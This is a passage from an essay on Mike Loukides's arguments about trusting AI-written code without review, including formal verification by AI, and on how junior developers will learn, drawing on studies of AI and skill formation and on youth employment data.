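| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. So the company cut back on human reading without any sudden drop in quality, which is what Loukides would have expected.

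This is weaker support for his proposal than it looks, because the company replaced much of its human review with AI review, and the study doesn't describe a switch to detailed specifications. People still looked at two thirds of the changes. He and colleagues also warn that reverts don't capture undiscovered defects or code that is becoming harder to maintain. Cognitive debt could build up for a long time before it showed in these figures.

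Other organizations have gone less far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations with AI projects, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The review rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower.

### What a proof can replace

Tests check a program on particular inputs, but a formal proof can cover every possible input. For instance, a proof can show that a sorting function puts every list in order. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because a small, trustworthy program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones.

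Until recently such proofs took experts years. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries during a few weeks' project with the company Theorem. The team started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. Claude proved that the compiled test programs would exit normally, with no crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian news site OpenNET (2026), and nobody has to read them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

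This is the best example so far of people being able to trust something about code without reading it, but the guarantee is narrow. A program that runs without crashing can still refund the wrong customer, for example. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs cover 239 specific ways into the libraries, under a simplified model of the computer, and don't rule out other bugs.

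The project also started with most of what it needed for its specifications, because the fuzz tests already existed. A specification written from scratch is easy to get wrong. If it requires only that a sorting function return a list in order, a function that always returns an empty list can be proved to satisfy it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

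AI makes such mistakes too. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an AI tool that had to formalize the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number makes 3^x equal 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but Keles (2026) similarly argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that somebody has to check the definitions a proof depends on, even if nobody needs to check the proof itself.

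Many of the remaining bugs break rules that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behavior that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and reports that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. These implicit rules are the unstated assumptions Loukides wrote about in 2025. AI can help look for them, but sometimes only the people on the project know what the rule was.

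### Are his own conditions met?

In his early essays, Loukides wanted precise descriptions, reliable code and safe changes before people stopped reading AI-written code. Some code now comes close to meeting those conditions. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, conforms to its published standard. The standard defines what the code must do, and an agent that changes the code can try to prove that the new version conforms too.

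Most software has no such standard. Somebody has to work out the rules for the shop's returns, and will probably forget a few. Agents now fix many of their own mistakes, but reviewers at the company in He's study still commented on a fifth of all changes. Agents have contributed least in old code, where it is most important to change one part without disturbing the rest.

Loukides didn't return to his conditions in 2026. In March he argued that reading every line isn't worth the effort, which can be true of some code even if the conditions aren't met. How much people must understand then depends on what the code does. Willison doesn't worry much about the details of code that fetches data from a database and passes it on, because he can try it out and make a good guess at how it works. But when the core of an application becomes a black box, he worries because he can no longer plan what to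 build next.

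## How will people learn to program, and where will senior developers come from?

Most senior developers learned to judge code by writing a lot of it, usually the small, routine kind that AI now writes. If juniors skip that stage, it isn't obvious how they will learn to tell whether an agent has built the core of an application well. Loukides has been writing about this problem since at least 2024.

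### What separates a senior from a junior

In *Seniors and Juniors* (2025), Loukides lists what people expect of junior and senior developers. A junior knows one or two programming languages, a few basic algorithms and common tools such as Git, which tracks changes to code. A senior can learn a new language in days. More importantly, seniors have worked on large projects and old code, and they can debug, understand what an organization needs from its software, mentor newcomers and take responsibility for major decisions.

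Loukides calls languages and algorithms "table stakes", the minimum a programmer needs to know. A junior developer asked to write a shop's returns software might start with the function that issues refunds. A senior developer would want to know who asked for the new system, what was wrong with the old one, and who will maintain the replacement.

Loukides still wants people to learn the basics, including sorting, even though every language comes with a sorting function and almost nobody will need to write one. Sorting is easy to describe and has many solutions, so it's a good way to learn general techniques. Quicksort, for example, shows how to break a large problem into smaller ones of the same kind. Comparing it with permutation sort teaches students to estimate how running time grows with the length of the list, which helps them spot generated code that works on short lists but is far too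 slow on long ones.

### Passing the hard part to someone else

Loukides took his main point about junior developers and AI from an email by Nat Torkington, a longtime O'Reilly author. When AI writes a function, somebody has to check whether it follows the team's conventions, handles errors correctly, and solves the problem in the best way. If the junior who requested the code doesn't do this, the senior who reviews it must, so the junior looks productive but has left the senior the part of the job that takes judgment.

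So juniors now need a senior's critical eye almost from their first day, before they've had time to develop one. Loukides therefore thinks AI widens the gap between juniors and seniors, although many people first expected it to help beginners most.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the kind of problem that Torkington described. They studied 718 firms and compared those that had adopted AI tools with those that hadn't yet. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The figures are for whole firms, so they don't show that juniors were responsible. AI reviewers can now do some of the checking, especially of conventions and error handling, but less of the checking that depends on unwritten knowledge.

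### Fluency and the phrase book

In *Programming, Fluency, and AI*, Loukides (2024) compares a programmer who depends on AI to a traveler with a phrase book, who can get through a summer of backpacking but couldn't hold a job in the language. He had been using pandas, a Python library for analyzing tables of data, and asking a language model how to write each line. Every answer was correct, but he got stuck because he needed reset_index(), a command that renumbers a table's rows, and hadn't known to ask about it.

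When he described the whole problem to a second model in one longer prompt, its answer used the command. Loukides admits that a reader could draw the opposite lesson, that people don't need to know the details if they let AI handle the whole problem. That lesson looks stronger now that agents routinely take on whole tasks. He also worries more broadly that people who don't know what is possible will have trouble asking for it or testing what they get, and this concern holds up better. He thinks such people are easy to replace because they can't do anything that AI can't.

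### Exercises with a known answer

Loukides thinks juniors should learn to understand problems, design and debug software, and think about how a program will change over the years. He also thinks they should learn to use AI critically, and in *Preparing for AI* he passes on two exercises from Andrew Stellman, who writes programming books for O'Reilly.

The first is to paste in a program you wrote yourself and ask the AI to add comments explaining it. Since you know what the code does and why, you can see where the AI has misunderstood it. Beginners lack that knowledge when they inspect code they couldn't have written.

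The other exercise is to have the AI write unit tests. The logic of a test is usually simple, so mistakes are easy to spot, and asking for a test forces you to decide what the function should do. For a function that checks whether a customer can return shoes within 30 days, you have to specify the inputs, the form of the answer and the expected results. A student who can't say whether a return on day 30 is accepted, or whether the count begins with the order or the delivery, doesn't understand the problem yet.

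### Can AI be the mentor?

Neither exercise replaces an experienced person who notices what the learner has missed. Loukides (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could fill that role. He told it to act as a mentor, using one of Ethan and Lilach Mollick's classroom prompts, then answered its questions about his goals and background and pasted in two of his own programs.

One was a ten-year-old Ruby program that finds prime numbers. ChatGPT suggested better names, found a print statement Loukides had left in after debugging, and warned that the way the program read its input could leave it open to attack. The other program used Python to analyze a survey. ChatGPT again gave sensible advice about style but missed two bigger problems. A standard pandas function, groupby(), would have simplified the code, and several lines prepared data for graphs but did nothing useful because he had accidentally left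 out the lines that drew them. ChatGPT agreed about both problems once he mentioned them and praised his insight, but he wanted a mentor who would notice them first.

It also kept rewriting his code, which he didn't think was a mentor's job. The last rewrite didn't work at all, and an earlier one removed the "No answer" rows after calculating percentages instead of before. If 100 people take a survey, 40 say yes and 20 leave the question blank, the original method gives 50% (40 of the 80 who answered) and the new one gives 40%. Nothing crashes, so a beginner could easily miss the change.

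Loukides concluded that anyone serious about learning would soon need more than ChatGPT's advice. He wasn't much bothered by its mistakes, since you can learn something by following a bad suggestion to a dead end. His assessment of its ability is out of date, because AI now finds serious bugs that experts have missed. But a model that readily produces finished code can still hinder a learner. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer learning modes meant to help users understand the work as well as finish it.

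Mentoring also helps the mentor. Trisha Gee, a developer and author whom Loukides cites, argued this in *Rift Between Junior and Senior Developers* (2024). When she had more than ten years' experience, the people who challenged her most were juniors, who kept asking why she did things a certain way. Sometimes the answer was that she always had. Gee worried that seniors would spend their time coaching AI instead of juniors. She also wrote that AI doesn't ask questions. That is too strong, since the Mollicks' prompt had made ChatGPT do so a year earlier, but few people set up their tools to question them.

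Junior developers may now be asking their seniors fewer but better questions. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) draws 13 accounts from interviews with junior developers. In 12 of them, the developers had stopped asking colleagues about syntax or which library to choose, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and architecture, the subjects Loukides wants seniors to teach. Most also thought they learned less deeply with AI than they would have by reading and by trial and error.

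### The algorithm he didn't learn

Loukides had a similar experience. In *Grief and the Nonprofessional Programmer* (2026), he describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for interactive animations of algorithms he picked from a book. One was Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network.

Say the road from A to B is 4 miles long, the road from A to C is 1 mile, and the road from C to B is 2 miles. The algorithm starts at A and records the distances to B and C as 4 miles and 1 mile. It then moves to the nearest place it hasn't visited, which is C, and checks whether going through C shortens any other route. The route to B through C is only 3 miles, so 3 replaces 4. The algorithm repeats this until it has visited every place.

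Claude's animation worked, and Loukides enjoyed making it. Then he realized he still had only a vague idea of how the algorithm worked. He would have had to learn the algorithm to write the program himself. He admitted he had been too lazy to look it up, and this bothered him.

This led him to question a comparison he had often made between AI and the move from assembly to higher-level languages. He still considers it valid, but sees an important difference. Assembly is a poor way to learn graph theory or signal processing because programmers have to know what they are doing before they start. With Fortran and its successors, they could start with a half-understood idea and come to understand it by writing code. Higher-level languages therefore gave people a better way to learn about a problem, whereas delegating the code to AI can take that away. Loukides wondered whether people who delegate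 their understanding of old problems will be able to solve new ones. He also considered that the thinking might just move up a level, to writing specifications.

He could have asked Claude to explain the algorithm, and an animation is a good teaching aid. But he got his result without having to understand the algorithm, so he was under no pressure to learn it. Recent experiments suggest that this pressure matters a great deal.

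### What happens when people learn with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program for safety researchers. Both groups had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks using Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. Trio was new to all of them. One group had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

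The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower. News reports often say "17% lower", but 17 is the gap in percentage points. The AI group finished only about two minutes faster on average, which could easily be chance, though four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions. The group without AI had run into and fixed more errors, which was probably good practice.

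The averages hide large differences within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of its members by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
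| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the other twelve averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. The two who did best let AI write the code, as Loukides did with his animation, but then questioned it until they understood the code. This supports his distinction between AI as a crutch and AI as a learning tool. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have just asked better questions, and two people are far too few to recommend a method.

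The study also included few beginners. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) calls the participants "mostly junior", but the paper shows that more than half had programmed for at least seven years and only four for three years or less. The study shows what happens when working programmers learn a new tool in a hurry, but it can't show whether they would have caught up a month later.

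Anthropic expected coding agents to have a larger effect on learning than a chat assistant. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 54 computer science students, who built a variation of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own programs and tried to add features with only the chatbot's help.

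The agent users did better on the original task but understood their code much less. They were only slightly better at extending it, and that advantage came from starting with a more complete program. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them, though they still preferred the agent.

Balepur and colleagues also found that, in both groups, students who already knew more about web programming understood their code better. But with the agent, novices' first programs were as good as those of the more knowledgeable students. So a teacher or employer who sees only the finished programs can't tell which students understand their code.

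### Teachers who can't see how students work

Universities already have this problem. *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (Lau, Boroojeni and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of 169 teachers and interviews with 13 others who had redesigned their courses because of AI. Sam Lau, who teaches at the University of California San Diego, summarized the results in an April 2026 article for O'Reilly. One instructor with 450 students found that a third of them scored zero when they had to write a short function from scratch under supervision, although their homework grades had been fine.

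Some of the instructors' solutions resemble what Loukides recommends. One instructor had students submit a design document before they could ask AI for code, and another built a chatbot that explained concepts without writing programs. Others gave more credit for explaining the work aloud. But talking to every student takes a lot of staff. One course needed more than 50 to hold weekly meetings with 300 students.

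Few teachers have that kind of help. Lau had trouble finding instructors who had changed more than their course policies, and 53% of those surveyed said they lacked the resources to use AI well in teaching. Some students will therefore graduate with good grades but little practice, and will depend on their first employer for that practice.

### Who will pay to train them?

Loukides asks where the next senior developers will come from if companies stop hiring juniors. He repeated this argument in *Firing Junior Developers Is Indeed the "Dumbest Thing"* (2025), whose title quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services. Loukides also quotes Forrest Brazeal, a writer on cloud computing, who describes not hiring juniors as borrowing from the future.

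The argument is right about the industry as a whole, but it gives a single company little reason to train juniors, because the company can hire seniors trained elsewhere. Suppose a junior costs an employer $40,000 more than their work is worth in the first year, and is worth $25,000 more than their salary in each later year. If they stay four years, the employer gains $35,000. If a competitor hires them away after two, the employer loses $15,000 and the competitor gets a trained developer.

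Kent Beck, who created the development method Extreme Programming, thinks AI has improved these odds. He describes juniors who spend 20 minutes evaluating options that AI has found, instead of three hours searching, and use the time they save to learn (quoted in Willison, 2025). If that cut the first-year loss in the example to $20,000, the employer would still be $5,000 ahead if the junior left after two years. Beck means only juniors who don't accept whatever the AI produces, and whose managers don't fill the saved time with more features.

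Participants at a retreat held by the consultancy Thoughtworks went further, according to findings quoted by Willison (2026). They thought juniors were more profitable than ever and better with AI tools than seniors, who have old habits to unlearn. They worried more about mid-level engineers who were hired during the long boom and may never have learned the fundamentals. These are experienced people's impressions, given without figures, and they seem to conflict with what employers are doing.

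The best hiring data come from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. For example, if the number of young workers in less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, the number in the most exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 89. Their November 2025 version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a relative decline of 16% for young workers and steady employment for experienced workers in exposed jobs.

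Those figures cover many occupations, but developers show the same pattern. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports that employment fell notably among young developers, while it stayed stable or grew among older ones. Tech Times UK put the fall at 20%.

Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that critics have blamed interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the decline after excluding technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely. They also argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates are a poor explanation for a drop concentrated among beginners. This evidence makes AI a likely cause but doesn't prove it.

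The cause matters less to Loukides's argument than the result, which is that fewer young people are getting the experience they need to become senior developers. Beck and the retreat participants may be right that juniors are a better investment than they used to be. If so, many employers either haven't noticed or have decided that AI can do the work they once hired juniors for. In a 2025 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 54% of respondents expected AI coding tools to reduce junior hiring in the longer term.

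An employer might also doubt that it will need many seniors by the time today's juniors are ready. Loukides writes that "we will always need senior developers", but he doesn't defend the "always". Gee was more careful, allowing in 2024 that AI might one day replace experienced developers too. Agents can already complete some tasks that would take a skilled person several days, so this is a serious possibility within the years it takes to train a senior. But if a company stops training juniors and then finds it still needs seniors, it can't produce them quickly, and its competitors may not have any to spare.
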